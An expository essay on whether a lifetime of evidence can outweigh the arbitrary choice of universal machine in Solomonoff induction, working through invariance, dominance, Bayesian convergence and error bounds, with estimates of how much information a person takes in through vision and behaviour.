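# Whether a lifetime of evidence can outweigh an arbitrary starting point in Solomonoff induction

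## What is Solomonoff induction, and why might its starting point matter?

Solomonoff induction is an idealised method for predicting the next observation in a sequence. The American mathematician Ray Solomonoff published it in 1964. It is a form of Bayesian reasoning, in which a learner gives every hypothesis some probability before seeing any evidence (the prior) and then revises those probabilities as evidence comes in. Bayesian theory has an exact rule for revising probabilities but, on the usual view, almost no rules for choosing the starting ones. Philosophers call this gap the problem of the priors. Solomonoff addressed it by counting anything a computer program can express as a hypothesis and giving more probability to hypotheses with shorter programs.

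Rathmanner and Hutter (2011), in *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction*, argue that Solomonoff induction solves the problem of how to reason from past to future. Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff induction*, doubts that any method can deserve the name "universal". One reason for doubt is that the length of a program depends on the machine that runs it, and the theory doesn't specify which machine to use. Sterkenburg calls this "widely perceived to be a main challenge". Wei Dai raises the same puzzle in the forum post *Open Problems Related to Solomonoff Induction*, suggesting that simplicity may be subjective if a formal version of Occam's razor has a free parameter.

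### Programs, machines and coin flips

A Turing machine, which Alan Turing introduced in 1936, is a minimal model of a computer. It has a tape of symbols, a head that reads and writes them, and a fixed table of rules. Most Turing machines do one job, but a universal machine can do the job of any other once it reads a description of that machine. There are infinitely many universal machines because there are infinitely many ways to encode these descriptions, and Rathmanner and Hutter point out that choosing a universal machine amounts to choosing an encoding.

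Solomonoff's theory uses machines that read their input, the program, from left to right and print their output from left to right, never erasing what they have printed. The output stands for the learner's observations, in bits. The online tutorial *A Technical Introduction to Solomonoff Induction without K-Complexity* explains how one stream of bits can hold both a description of a machine and the input for that machine. The stream opens with a code for the description's length, which shows where the description ends and the input begins.

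Now let someone toss a fair coin for every bit of the input. Most random inputs do nothing interesting, but any particular program of n bits turns up with probability 2 to the power of minus n. The Solomonoff prior of a string x on a machine U is the probability that U, reading such coin tosses, prints x first. As a formula:

M_U(x) = the sum of 2^(−length of p), over all minimal programs p that make U print x first.

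"Minimal" means that p has no idle bits at the end; without that condition the sum would count the same program many times over.

This definition favors short programs even though the coin treats every input alike, and Rathmanner and Hutter explain why. Suppose all inputs of some great length, say a million bits, are equally probable. A program that does its work in the first 100 bits appears in one input for every way of filling the remaining 999,900 bits. A program that needs 101 bits appears in half as many. Each extra bit of program length therefore halves the probability that the program contributes to its output.

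On a machine that reads the programming language Python directly, a string of a thousand zeros has a much higher prior than a patternless string of a thousand bits. *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* (Neth, 2022) gives a toy Python program for the zeros, an endless loop that prints 0. The program has about twenty characters, or some 170 bits at eight bits a character, so the prior of the zeros is at least about 2⁻¹⁷⁰. The shortest program for the patternless string is in effect the word "print" followed by the string itself, so its prior is somewhere near 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰. If coin tosses had produced the observations directly, with no machine in between, both strings would have had a probability of exactly 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰.

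The length of the shortest program for a string is its Kolmogorov complexity. Andrey Kolmogorov, Gregory Chaitin and Solomonoff developed the idea independently in the 1960s, and Gács and Vitányi (2011), in *Raymond J. Solomonoff 1926-2009*, credit Solomonoff with having it first. Programs can also describe random processes, such as tosses of a biased coin. For these it is easier to start from the hypotheses and give each one a weight of 2^(−K), where K is the length of the shortest program on the learner's machine for the process it describes. A weighted sum over all such hypotheses gives the same probabilities as the coin-toss definition to within a constant factor, so one can use whichever suits the problem.

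### Predicting by striking out programs

The learner then predicts by ordinary conditioning. After seeing a string x, it discards every program whose output conflicts with x and keeps the relative weights of the rest. The probability that 1 comes next is the share of the remaining weight that belongs to programs that print 1 next, which is M_U(x1) divided by M_U(x). Some programs print nothing after x, so the shares for 0 and 1 can add up to less than one, and theorists usually rescale them. A separate difficulty in using the prior is that no algorithm can compute it exactly.

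Suppose a learner has seen eight zeros and only two programs fit that data. Program A, which is 10 bits long, prints zeros for ever. Program B, which is 13 bits long, prints eight zeros and then ones for ever. Because A is three bits shorter, the odds are 2³ to 1 in its favour, so the learner expects another zero with probability 8/9. B's *prior disadvantage*, the base-2 logarithm of the prior odds against it, is three bits. The eight zeros have not changed those odds, since both programs predicted them.

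On another universal machine, V, the lengths could be reversed, with 13 bits for A and 10 for B. A learner who uses V, sees the same eight zeros and applies the same rule expects a *one* with probability 8/9. Neth connects this with a puzzle from the philosopher Nelson Goodman. An emerald is "grue" if it is green and someone has already observed it, or blue and nobody has yet. Every emerald observed so far fits "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" equally well. Which word is simpler depends on the language, since a speaker whose basic words included "grue" would need a roundabout definition for "green". Neth concludes that without a reason to prefer a natural machine over a "gruesome" one, the Solomonoff prior gives no reason to expect the next bit to be zero.

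### Why a change of machine costs only a constant

Defenders of the theory have a reply, and it rests on a short piece of mathematics called the invariance theorem. Let the learner's machine be U, and let a critic prefer V. Because U is universal, there is some finite string of bits that, at the front of the input, makes U behave exactly like V from then on. Programmers would call that string an interpreter for V. The length of the shortest one is the *compiler constant*, c(U to V). Any program that works on V also works on U with the interpreter in front of it, so for every string x:

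(shortest program for x on U) ≤ (shortest program for x on V) + c(U to V).

Swapping the machines gives a second inequality, whose constant, c(V to U), may differ from the first. Together, the two inequalities imply that changing the machine changes the length of the shortest program for x by at most a constant, which is the same for every x. This result is called the invariance theorem.

Rathmanner and Hutter give the example of someone who tries to cheat by inventing a programming language in which a long irregular string is a built-in variable called j. The string looks simple in that language, because "print j" describes it completely. But an interpreter for the language, written for an ordinary processor, has to contain the whole string, so the length saved in the program is added back in the compiler constant. They find this reassuring, since anyone who measures lengths on ordinary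 hardware will notice the trick. The example can also be worrying, because a designer can hide any amount of information inside a machine. The compiler constant is therefore finite for each pair of machines but has no upper bound across all pairs.

The same interpreter links the two priors. When U reads coin tosses, there is a probability of 2^(−c(U to V)) that the first c(U to V) tosses happen to spell out the interpreter for V. If they do, U becomes, for all later purposes, a copy of V reading coin tosses. The chance that U prints x first is therefore at least the chance of that lucky start times the chance that V prints x first:

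M_U(x) ≥ 2^(−c(U to V)) × M_V(x), for every string x.

This property is called *dominance*. The first prior gives every string at least a fixed fraction of the probability that the second gives it, and the same is true with the priors swapped, using the other constant. A universal machine's prior also dominates the priors of machines that are not universal. *Solomonoff Induction and Singular Integrals* (2026) states that, for any machine T of this type, M_U(x) is at least 2^(−length of T's code) times the probability of x on T.

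Dominance is stronger than it may look. For any two Solomonoff priors, the ratio between the probabilities they assign to a string never passes a fixed limit, whatever the string and however long it is. McQueen and Müller (2026), in *Realism about the external world*, compare this with the relation between a fair coin and one that is almost fair. If the second coin lands heads 51 per cent of the time, a run of n heads is 1.02ⁿ times as probable on it as on the fair coin. After a thousand heads the ratio is about 400 million, and it grows with every further head. McQueen and Müller report that, because dominance limits the ratio, researchers in algorithmic information theory have treated the choice of machine as largely insignificant and prove only theorems that hold whichever machine one picks.

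In prediction, there is a cap on the total error that a badly chosen machine can cause. Leike (2016) states in *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* that changing the machine changes the number of mistakes only by a constant. Bayesians have long answered complaints about arbitrary priors in a similar way, by showing that, under suitable conditions, differences between priors wash out as shared evidence accumulates. Neth describes the defence of Solomonoff's theory as a version of that answer. Rathmanner and Hutter accordingly hold that the choice of machine is "only an issue for 'short' sequences".

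The theorem does not settle what counts as short. Sterkenburg warns that the phrase "up to a constant" is "not innocuous", because the result depends on whether the machines or the sequence are fixed first. For any two fixed machines, the difference between their measures of complexity per bit shrinks to zero as the sequence grows, but for any fixed sequence, one can find two machines whose measures of its complexity differ by as much as one likes. If the compiler constant were a million bits, for illustration, the two measures could differ by at most a thousandth of a bit per bit of data for a sequence of a billion bits. For a sequence of ten thousand bits, the theorem would rule out almost nothing, because one machine could have a five-bit program for it while the other needed all ten thousand bits, and the difference would still be far below a million.

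A limit on how much program lengths differ between two machines does not guarantee that the machines agree about what happens next. Changing machines can lengthen one hypothesis and shorten its rival, shifting a prior disadvantage by as much as c(U to V) plus c(V to U). In the example of the eight zeros, it shifted by six bits, enough to change a probability of 8/9 to 1/9. *Approximate Solomonoff Induction* (2026) gives a matching bound for the weight of a single hypothesis. If neither constant exceeds c, the weights on the two machines differ by a factor of at most 4^c. If c is 100 bits, which would be tiny for an interpreter in any everyday programming language, that bound is 2²⁰⁰, or about 10⁶⁰.

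### Being "only finitely wrong"

In his 2021 essay *On the Universal Distribution* (another name for the Solomonoff prior), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith argues that "only finitely worse" is weak praise unless we know how much worse. He imagines a student who has not handed in her homework and protests that she would have finished it in some finite amount of time. Her teacher will reply that she needed to finish in the time she had. Similarly, a learner has a finite life, but the proof that the machine's influence fades is about infinite sequences.

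Carlsmith's proposal is to compare three quantities:

1. the amount of information that a person receives over a lifetime;
2. the number of bits it takes to get close to the truth from an arbitrary starting point;
3. the number of bits it takes for one arbitrary universal machine to simulate another.

If the amount of information in a lifetime is larger than both of the other numbers, the evidence will probably outweigh the starting point. If it is smaller, a person who reasoned exactly as Solomonoff prescribed could still have beliefs at the end of their life that depend heavily on an arbitrary choice of machine.

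Carlsmith uses a placeholder for the information in a lifetime, ten megabytes a second for thirty years, which comes to a little under 10¹⁶ bytes. He says he has no estimate for the bits needed to reach the truth or for the bits one machine needs to simulate another (the compiler constant). He has a "hazy" expectation that both are larger than the lifetime's information, because most finite numbers are larger than whichever one you name. This argument is weak because compiler constants are the lengths of particular interpreters, not random draws from the whole numbers, and one would have to look at some machines to find out how long those interpreters are.

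Carlsmith acknowledges that he may lack intuitions that other people have, and that it would help a good deal if most universal machines could simulate one another with short programs. He sees no reason to expect this, since universal machines can be arbitrarily complicated. His example is a machine that carries out many junk instructions before it prints anything. This example doesn't quite support his worry because, as Rathmanner and Hutter note, complexity depends only on which outputs go with which inputs, not on how a machine is built. A machine that runs junk instructions and then prints the same output has the same prior as one that doesn't, and the compiler constant between them is zero. But his worry still applies to the many machines whose pairing of programs with outputs takes a great many bits to describe.

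He also acknowledges that the worry applies to other Bayesians, who have arbitrary priors too and no guarantee that a lifetime of evidence will correct them. His objection is only that Solomonoff induction, despite its theorems, is not obviously any better off.

The second and third quantities in the comparison overlap. By the invariance theorem, the length of the truth on the learner's machine is at most its length on a better machine plus the compiler constant between the two, so a short interpreter for a machine on which the truth is short would make both quantities small. All three quantities are measured in bits, but they may not be directly comparable. The first counts data received, while the other two count program length, and a bit of data need not provide one bit of evidence for distinguishing between hypotheses.

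## How does evidence make up a prior disadvantage?

A bit of evidence is one or more observations that together double the odds of one hypothesis against another. A hypothesis whose program is one bit longer than its rival's starts with half the rival's weight, so one bit of evidence in its favour makes their weights equal. Since both are measured in bits, evidence can be subtracted directly from a difference in program length.

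The sum comes from Bayes' theorem in its ratio form, which the philosopher James Hawthorne sets out in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Inductive Logic*. The final odds between two hypotheses are the prior odds multiplied by the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the evidence on one hypothesis divided by its probability on the other. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition, with one term for each observation:

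final log odds = prior log odds + sum of the log likelihood ratios.

Hawthorne stresses that the likelihood ratios "carry the full import of the evidence". Two people who disagree only about priors add the same sum of log likelihood ratios to different log prior odds.

If the true hypothesis starts c bits behind a rival, the two become equally probable after c bits of evidence in its favour. If they are the only hypotheses, each then has a probability of one half. From there, reaching a probability of 99 per cent (odds of 99 to 1) takes another 6.6 bits, and reaching 99.9 per cent takes about 10. These extra amounts don't depend on c, so when c is large, nearly all the evidence is needed to make up the initial disadvantage.

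Hawthorne's example is a bent coin that lands heads 72 times in 100 tosses. One hypothesis puts the chance of heads at 3/4 and the other at 1/2. Each head adds log₂(0.75/0.5), or 0.585 bits, of evidence for the 3/4 hypothesis, and each tail subtracts one bit, for a total of 72 × 0.585 − 28, or about 14.1 bits. If someone initially thought the 1/2 hypothesis a hundred times as likely as the 3/4 hypothesis, the 3/4 hypothesis would start 6.6 bits behind and finish 7.5 bits ahead, at odds of nearly 180 to 1.

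### How fast the bits come in

Once we have the evidence, it is easy to calculate whether it makes up the prior disadvantage. How long it takes to collect enough evidence depends on how much the two hypotheses' predictions differ.

Suppose that a coin really lands heads 60 per cent of the time, and that the learner's prior favours a fair coin by 300 bits. (Three hundred bits is about 38 characters of program text, so this is not an extravagant figure.) A head is 1.2 times as probable on the true hypothesis as on the rival, which is worth 0.263 bits. A tail is 0.8 times as probable and costs 0.322 bits. The average flip therefore yields

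0.6 × 0.263 − 0.4 × 0.322 = about 0.029 bits.

At that rate the true hypothesis needs about 10,300 flips to make up 300 bits, and about 230 more to reach a posterior probability of 99 per cent. But the total evidence varies by chance, with a standard deviation of about 29 bits over 10,300 flips, so at that point the true hypothesis has only an even chance of being ahead. It needs about 12,100 flips for a 95 per cent chance of being ahead.

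The same calculation for other coins, always against a fair-coin rival with a lead of 300 bits, gives very different waiting times:

| True chance of heads | Average bits of evidence per flip | Flips to make up 300 bits |
|---|---|---|
| 51% | 0.00029 | 1,040,000 |
| 60% | 0.029 | 10,300 |
| 75% | 0.19 | 1,590 |
| 90% | 0.53 | 565 |
| 100% | 1 | 300 |

When a coin's bias is small, the average evidence per flip is proportional to the square of the gap between the two hypotheses' predictions, so a coin with a tenth of the bias needs a hundred times as many flips to make up the same disadvantage. Against the hypothesis that the coin is fair, only a coin that always lands heads gives a full bit of evidence per bit of data. One bit of data can give more if the rival hypothesis assigned a very low probability to what happened. For example, an outcome with a probability of one half under the true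 hypothesis and one in a thousand under the rival gives about nine bits of evidence.

If two hypotheses assign the same probability to every possible observation, evidence never changes the ratio between their probabilities. As Hawthorne writes in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Inductive Logic*, "no amount of evidence can support one over the other". Hypotheses that agree only up to a certain date, such as "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue", are in the same position until that date.

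### Hawthorne's convergence theorem

Critics of Bayesian convergence theorems complain that they guarantee agreement only in an infinitely long run. Hawthorne's *likelihood ratio convergence theorem* is meant to answer them by giving explicit rates for finite amounts of evidence. It contains no prior probabilities, so it applies whatever the starting odds. The theorem has two parts.

The part that Hawthorne names the falsification theorem is about observations that could refute the rival outright. Suppose that, if the true hypothesis holds, each of m independent observations has a probability of at least δ of turning out in a way that the rival rules out. The chance that at least one of them does so is then at least

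1 − (1 − δ)^m.

With δ at 0.1, 19 observations give at least an 86.5 per cent chance of refutation, and 44 give at least 99 per cent. Hawthorne gives the example of two theories, one on which protons decay very rarely and one on which they never do. If the first is right and detectors watch enough protons for long enough, they will almost surely detect a decay, which would refute the second. The size of the prior disadvantage makes no difference in such cases, because a refuted rival has a probability of zero whether it began three bits ahead or three billion.

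Most statistical hypotheses rule nothing out, and for these Hawthorne has the probabilistic refutation theorem. Let D be the expected number of bits per observation, averaged over the observations (0.029 for the 60 per cent coin), and let q be a ceiling on the number of bits that any one outcome can count against the rival. The theorem's conditions require a ceiling of at least about 2.9. If nD is larger than c, the probability that n independent observations yield more than c bits is greater than

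1 − n q² / (nD − c)².

The numerator grows in proportion to n and the denominator roughly in proportion to n², so as n grows, the fraction approaches zero and the probability approaches one.

This rate is very cautious. For the 60 per cent coin and a disadvantage of 300 bits, the formula gives a 95 per cent chance of drawing level only after some 217,000 flips, about 18 times as many as the coin really needs. Hawthorne acknowledges the slack and illustrates it with a coin that lands heads two times in three, against a rival that puts the figure at one in three. For a 95 per cent chance of getting four bits of evidence, the formula asks for 204 tosses, while a direct calculation asks for 43. (Hawthorne's 204 comes from setting q to 1, below the minimum in the theorem's own statement. The figure is sound for this coin all the same, because the evidence from one toss has a variance of less than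 one.)

The theorem assumes that the observations are independent of one another on each hypothesis. Hawthorne thinks scientists can nearly always arrange this by bundling dependent observations together, and a more general version of the theorem does not need the assumption. The average yield D also must not decay too quickly. If each observation were expected to provide half as much evidence as the one before, the expected total would never exceed twice the amount from the first.

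Hawthorne argues that even very weak evidence will almost surely overcome a prior disadvantage if there is enough of it. That is correct as long as D, the average evidence per observation, stays above some fixed positive level. Overcoming a disadvantage of c then takes somewhat more than c/D observations, so whether a finite lifetime is long enough depends on whether it contains that many relevant observations.

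### From one rival to all of them

The argument so far compares the true hypothesis with one alternative. Solomonoff induction includes infinitely many, and whenever the evidence counts against the strongest alternative, another can replace it. Comparing each one with the true hypothesis separately would be hopeless, but dominance covers them all at once.

It is easiest to start from the version of the prior that weights hypotheses directly by the length of their shortest programs. Let μ be the true source of the data, K its complexity on the learner's machine, and ξ the learner's weighted mixture of all the hypotheses. The true source is one of the terms in that mixture, and no other term is negative, so

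ξ(x) ≥ 2^(−K) × μ(x), for every string x.

Next, score each prediction by its log loss, the number of bits of surprise. A predictor that gave the actual outcome a probability of 1/2 suffers one bit of loss, and one that gave it 1/8 suffers three. The probabilities of successive outcomes multiply to give the probability of the whole string, so the losses add up to minus the logarithm of that probability. Taking logarithms of the inequality gives

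(learner's total log loss) − (total log loss of someone who knew μ) = log₂(μ(x)/ξ(x)) ≤ K.

In *On Universal Prediction and Bayesian Confirmation*, Hutter (2007) derives the usual form of the bound, which averages over the sequences the true source might produce. The learner's total expected excess log loss is at most K bits, however long the sequence is. For the coin-toss version of the prior, the bound is K bits plus a constant.

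The learner can thus lose at most K bits in total by not knowing the truth at the start. Suppose the shortest program for the 60 per cent coin is 300 bits long. Whenever the learner predicts heads with a probability of one half, its expected loss is 0.029 bits more than that of someone who knew the bias. It can therefore make that prediction, on average, no more than about 10,300 times. The figure is the same as in the two-hypothesis case, but it now holds against every computable rival, including combinations of rivals that take turns in the lead.

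The learner can predict well even if its list doesn't contain the exact truth. If the coin's bias were a number whose digits followed no rule, no finite program would describe it. But 10,000 flips reveal the bias only to within about half a percentage point, so the learner doesn't need all of the digits. For mixtures over families of hypotheses with continuous parameters, such as the bias of a coin, Hutter finds that under mild conditions the excess loss grows by only about half a bit per parameter each time the amount of data doubles. The Solomonoff mixture dominates any such mixture that a computer can calculate, so its loss exceeds that mixture's by at most the length of the program for that mixture.

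A learner can have a small log loss without finding the true hypothesis. Hutter (2011) points out in *Universal Learning Theory* that the learner's probabilities may never concentrate on the truth if a rival hypothesis becomes indistinguishable from it in the long run. The learner will still predict well, because by then the two hypotheses make nearly the same predictions.

### Solomonoff's bound on squared error

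Solomonoff measured error more directly, by the gap between the learner's probability for the next bit and the true probability. His convergence theorem of 1978 is about the squares of these gaps, and it follows from the bound on log loss with one extra step. For an outcome with two possibilities, the expected excess log loss of a single prediction is always at least 2/ln 2, or about 2.89, times the squared gap. (For the 60 per cent coin and a prediction of one half, the gap is 0.1, so the inequality gives at least 0.0289 bits. The actual figure is 0.0290.) The excess log losses add up to at most K bits, and therefore

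expected sum of (learner's probability − true probability)² ≤ ½ × K × ln 2, or about 0.35 K.

Solomonoff states the theorem for a learner that rescales the probabilities for 0 and 1 so that they add up to one. Rescaling can only raise the probability of a string, so dominance still holds. In *Three Kinds of Probabilistic Induction*, Solomonoff (2003) reports that Péter Gács also proved the theorem without rescaling, though with a much larger constant.

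For a source of 300 bits, the squared errors add up to about 104 at most. A prediction that is off by 0.1 adds 0.01 to this total, so on average no more than about 10,400 predictions can be off by at least 0.1. The limit is about 420 for errors of at least 0.5 and about a million for errors of at least 0.01. Solomonoff calls the theorem "a very powerful result" and infers that the errors must shrink faster than 1/n as the number n of observations grows. That is right for the squared errors if they shrink steadily, but the errors themselves need only shrink faster than 1/√n. The finite total also doesn't determine when the errors occur.

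Solomonoff also considers the objection that a learning system questioned about algebra until it makes hardly any mistakes will make larger errors when the questions switch to linguistics. He agrees, and replies that a source able to answer questions on both subjects has a much longer description than one limited to algebra. The K in the bound is the complexity of whatever produces the whole sequence, including the parts the learner has yet to meet. A learner that has predicted well for years may therefore have made only a small part of the total error that the bound allows.

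The bound on squared error limits an average over everything the source might have produced, so a particular learner could have a larger error. Hutter shows that much larger errors are rare. He uses a slightly different measure of error, the squared Hellinger distance, which adds up the squared differences between the square roots of the learner's probabilities and the true ones. The total averages at most K ln 2, or 208 for a source of 300 bits, and the chance that it exceeds that limit by more than 10 is at most 0.7 per cent.

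*New Error Bounds for Solomonoff Prediction* notes that the 1978 theorem does not satisfactorily limit how many more wrong guesses the learner makes than someone who knows the source. Hutter gives a limit for the case where each of them always guesses the bit they think more likely. The square root of the learner's expected number of wrong guesses then exceeds the square root of the informed person's by at most √(2 K ln 2), or about 20.4 for a source of 300 bits.

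For the 60 per cent coin, an informed guesser always says heads and is wrong 400,000 times in a million flips. The learner will be wrong at most about 426,000 times, well below the 500,000 expected from random guessing. Over 10,000 flips, however, the informed guesser is wrong 4,000 times and the learner's limit is about 7,000, which is worse than the 5,000 expected from random guessing. Both limits come from the same formula and the same 300 bits, but 10,000 flips is too little data for the formula to give a useful limit.

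### When the source leaves nothing to chance

The bound is simplest for a deterministic source, which produces a single fixed sequence. Someone who knew the sequence would have no log loss, so the learner's excess loss equals its total loss. Under the coin-toss prior, the K-bit program for the sequence contributes 2^(−K) to the probability of every initial segment. The learner's total log loss is therefore at most K bits, and this bound holds for the actual loss, not just the average.

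The learner's total loss is at most K bits, and it loses more than one bit each time it gives the correct bit a probability below one half, so this happens fewer than K times. For a deterministic source with K = 300, that means at most 299 times, even if the sequence never ends. *Algorithmic Complexity Bounds on Future Prediction Errors* bounds the total size of the errors. The amounts by which the learner's probabilities for the correct bits fall short of one add up to at most K ln 2, or about 208 when K = 300.

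The number is so small because the learner strikes out programs that fail to predict the correct bit. All the programs together start with a weight of at most one. Whenever the learner gives the correct bit a probability below one half, the programs it then strikes out hold more than half of the surviving weight, so the total more than halves. The true program's weight of 2^(−K) always survives, so this can't happen K times.

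Hutter contrasts this with a learner who works through a list of hypotheses in order, using each one until it makes a wrong prediction. If the true hypothesis is number m on the list, that learner can make m − 1 errors. There are about 2³⁰⁰ programs shorter than 300 bits, so a true hypothesis of 300 bits could be that far down a list ordered by length. Predicting by a weighted vote of all surviving hypotheses reduces the possible errors from about 2³⁰⁰ to about 300.

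No prior can do much better overall. There are 2³⁰⁰ sequences that begin with a block of 300 bits and continue with zeros forever, one for each possible block. Each has a program not much longer than 300 bits, because the program only has to contain the block and a short instruction. On average across these sequences, any method of guessing gets half of the first 300 bits wrong. Hutter uses a counting argument of this kind to conclude that errors in proportion to K are unavoidable for most sources. A learner can do better on some sources by giving them more weight in advance, but has to take that weight from others.

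### What a worse machine adds

The arbitrary choice of machine affects all these bounds through K. Suppose the source has a program of K bits on a good machine V, while the learner uses U. By the invariance theorem, the source's complexity on U is at most K + c, where c is the compiler constant c(U to V). The limit on total expected excess log loss therefore rises from K to at most K + c, and the limit on summed squared error rises by at most 0.35c. If the source is deterministic, the learner assigns the correct bit a probability below one half fewer than K + c times.

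In the coin example, the 300-bit description on U might consist of 20 bits for the coin on a good machine, V, and 280 bits for the interpreter. The learner could predict one half about 690 times on average before using up the allowance on V, compared with 10,300 times on U. Most of the possible delay on U would then come from the machine, and very little from the complexity of the coin.

Solomonoff doesn't regard this dependence on the machine as a defect. Researchers who know something about their subject can build short definitions of useful concepts into the machine, which makes K smaller and reduces the errors. He suggests that if the machine contains all the necessary prior knowledge, its probabilities are likely to be the best possible. However, a machine with unhelpful definitions makes K larger.

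One can also compare the two machines directly, without mentioning a true source. Taking logarithms of the dominance inequality between their priors gives

(total log loss on U) ≤ (total log loss on V) + c, for every string x.

This is a stronger kind of guarantee than the bound on squared error, which holds on average over what a computable source might produce. The comparison of log losses holds on every individual sequence and at every point along it. It makes no assumption about where the data come from, so it would hold even if no computer could generate them or if an opponent were choosing each bit to embarrass the learner. (Bayesians also have theorems on the merging of opinions, which concern agreement between forecasts and not their total cost.)

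However, the guarantee only compares the learner on U with V. If V predicts badly, the learner on U can do up to c bits worse. The same loss can also come from very different failures. If c is 100, the learner on U could give even odds to each of 100 bits of data that V predicted with certainty, or odds of about a thousand to one against each of ten such bits. If the source is the 60 per cent coin and V already has the bias right, the learner on U could predict one half about 3,400 times, on average, before falling 100 bits behind V.

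## How much information does a person receive in a lifetime?

Carlsmith's placeholder for the information in a lifetime is ten megabytes a second for thirty years, or about 7.6 × 10¹⁶ bits. Neuroscientists and psychologists have estimated several quantities that could replace it, from the signal in the eye's light-sensitive cells to an adult's knowledge of English. As lifetime totals, these estimates range from about 10¹⁸ bits down to about 10⁷. To make the rates comparable, the totals below assume thirty years of being awake for sixteen hours a day, or 6.3 × 10⁸ seconds. Living to eighty would increase the totals less than threefold, which is small compared with the range of the estimates.

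### What the eyes take in

The largest estimates are for vision. Zheng and Meister (2024), in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, start with the cones, the cells that handle daytime sight. The voltage across a cone varies over about 100 millivolts, with random fluctuations of about one millivolt, so the cell has roughly a hundred distinguishable levels. It can change about 20 times a second. A standard formula from information theory, the Shannon–Hartley theorem, turns these numbers into a capacity:

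20 × log₂(100²) = about 270 bits a second.

Six million cones in one eye could therefore carry 1.6 × 10⁹ bits a second, or about 10¹⁸ bits in thirty waking years. They would carry that much only if the light on every cone varied rapidly, over the whole range, and independently of the light on its neighbours, which is far from true of real scenes.

High-definition video shows roughly how much of a raw picture is repetition. At 1920 by 1080 pixels, 24 bits a pixel and 30 frames a second, uncompressed video takes about 1.5 billion bits a second, close to the capacity of the cones. The New York Times (2024) gives the rate for streaming high-definition video as about 5 million bits a second. Compression software removes the other 99.7 per cent, mostly by predicting each pixel from its neighbours and from earlier frames, and partly by dropping detail that viewers don't notice.

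The retina also compresses its signal before sending it to the brain. About a million nerve fibres leave each eye, carrying signals as brief electrical pulses called spikes. Zheng and Meister allow each fibre 50 spikes a second and each spike two bits, which gives at most 10⁸ bits a second, or 6 × 10¹⁶ bits over the waking hours of thirty years. Carlsmith's placeholder is close to this upper limit for one optic nerve. But a fibre averages 50 spikes a second only under particularly strong stimulation.

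Koch, McLean and colleagues (2006), in *How Much the Eye Tells the Brain*, measured how much information optic nerve fibres send in response to more natural scenes. They recorded from guinea pig retinas while projecting short films that imitated eye movements, moving objects and the animal's own motion. They showed each film 60 to 100 times, counting spike patterns that recurred at every showing as signal and variation between showings as noise. Noise made up about 70 per cent of the variability. After subtracting it, they found that the different types of cell averaged between 6 and 13 bits a second, and that the whole nerve, with its roughly 100,000 fibres, sent about 875,000 bits a second.

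The human figure is extrapolated from the guinea pig's. A human optic nerve has about ten times as many fibres, and if each sends as much information as a guinea pig's, the total is 8.75 million bits a second, or 5.5 × 10¹⁵ bits over the waking hours of thirty years. The real total is probably lower, because Koch and colleagues treated the cells as independent channels, while cells with overlapping views partly repeat one another. Their estimate is about a tenth of Zheng and Meister's ceiling mainly because the cells averaged only 3 to 10 spikes a second during the films. It is the best of the figures for the eye because it is based on recordings of cells responding to something like ordinary scenes.

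*The restless brain*, a paper about the brain's spontaneous activity, gives 10¹⁰ bits a second arriving at the retina, 10⁶ leaving it, 10⁴ reaching the layer of the visual cortex that receives input from the eyes, and 100 or fewer in conscious awareness. These are round orders of magnitude, and the 10⁶ figure doesn't fit well with the recordings, because it implies one bit a second per fibre and Koch and colleagues found at least six. The steep fall after the optic nerve matters more than any single step.

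### What people can act on

Zheng and Meister look at behaviour and get a much smaller number, about 10 bits a second across many tasks. Their estimate is based on how many different actions a person could have performed in a given time, counting only differences that matter to the task. *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (2026), a paper on brain–computer interfaces, gives the example of typing, where pressing a different key counts as information but pressing the same key slightly harder doesn't.

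A very fast typist copies 120 words a minute, or ten characters a second. English is so predictable that each new character gives someone who knows the language only about one bit of information, so the typist copies about ten bits a second. According to The New York Times, the average volunteer in a large Finnish study typed 51 words a minute, or about four bits a second.

Slow fingers don't explain the result, because tasks that separate perception from movement give similar rates:

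- A champion who solves a Rubik's cube blindfolded first inspects it for 5.5 seconds. The cube has about 2⁶⁵ arrangements, so the champion takes in 65 bits, or 11.8 a second.
- A champion at memorising a shuffled pack of cards needs 12.74 seconds. There are about 2²²⁶ possible orders, which makes 17.7 bits a second.
- The record for memorising binary digits in five minutes is 1,467, or 4.9 bits a second.

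A few tasks have rates above 10 bits a second. Zheng and Meister put reading at 28 to 45 bits a second. In a 1956 experiment, most viewers could name two of sixteen drawings after seeing them for half a second. Picking two nouns from a vocabulary of a thousand takes 20 bits, so their rate was 40 bits a second. At 10 bits a second, a person receives 6.3 × 10⁹ bits in the waking hours of thirty years. The full range of tasks, from 5 to 50 bits a second, gives between 3 × 10⁹ and 3 × 10¹⁰ bits.

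Zheng and Meister estimate that a person who lives a hundred years and never sleeps would absorb 3 × 10¹⁰ bits. They describe this person as absorbing information at the card champion's limit, but their calculation uses 10 bits a second. At the champion's rate of 17.7 bits a second, the total would be 5.6 × 10¹⁰ bits. Both totals are generous, since people reach such rates only in competitions or skilled work.

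Many readers have found 10 bits a second hard to believe, often because a single glance seems to reveal a whole scene in sharp detail. Zheng and Meister reply that this is an illusion, because resolution drops steeply a few degrees from the centre of gaze. People feel that the rest is sharp because they can look there whenever they like. Zheng and Meister also consider an artist who draws entire cities after a helicopter flight. Even if the artist correctly drew a thousand buildings, each in one of a thousand styles, that would be 10,000 bits over a 45-minute flight, or about four a second. The one report that points to a much higher rate, roughly 100 bits a second, dates from 1970 and describes a person who could mentally combine two random-dot images seen on different days. Zheng and Meister know of no later study that supports it.

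A harder objection is that the brain may absorb a great deal without anyone noticing. Zheng and Meister answer with an experiment that raised kittens surrounded by vertical stripes. The kittens saw only edges oriented within a band of about 40 degrees, instead of the full 180, and their visual cortex partly reorganised to match. Zheng and Meister calculate that a kitten that learned this perfectly would have acquired log₂(180/40), or about two bits. This fairly measures how much narrower the kitten's expectations became, but not how much relevant data it saw. An edge inside the band is 4.5 times as probable if all edges lie there than if every orientation is equally common. Each independent edge therefore gives about two bits of evidence for the narrow band, and a thousand edges give about two thousand. A learner can thus receive many more bits of evidence for a simple conclusion than it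 needs to write the conclusion down.

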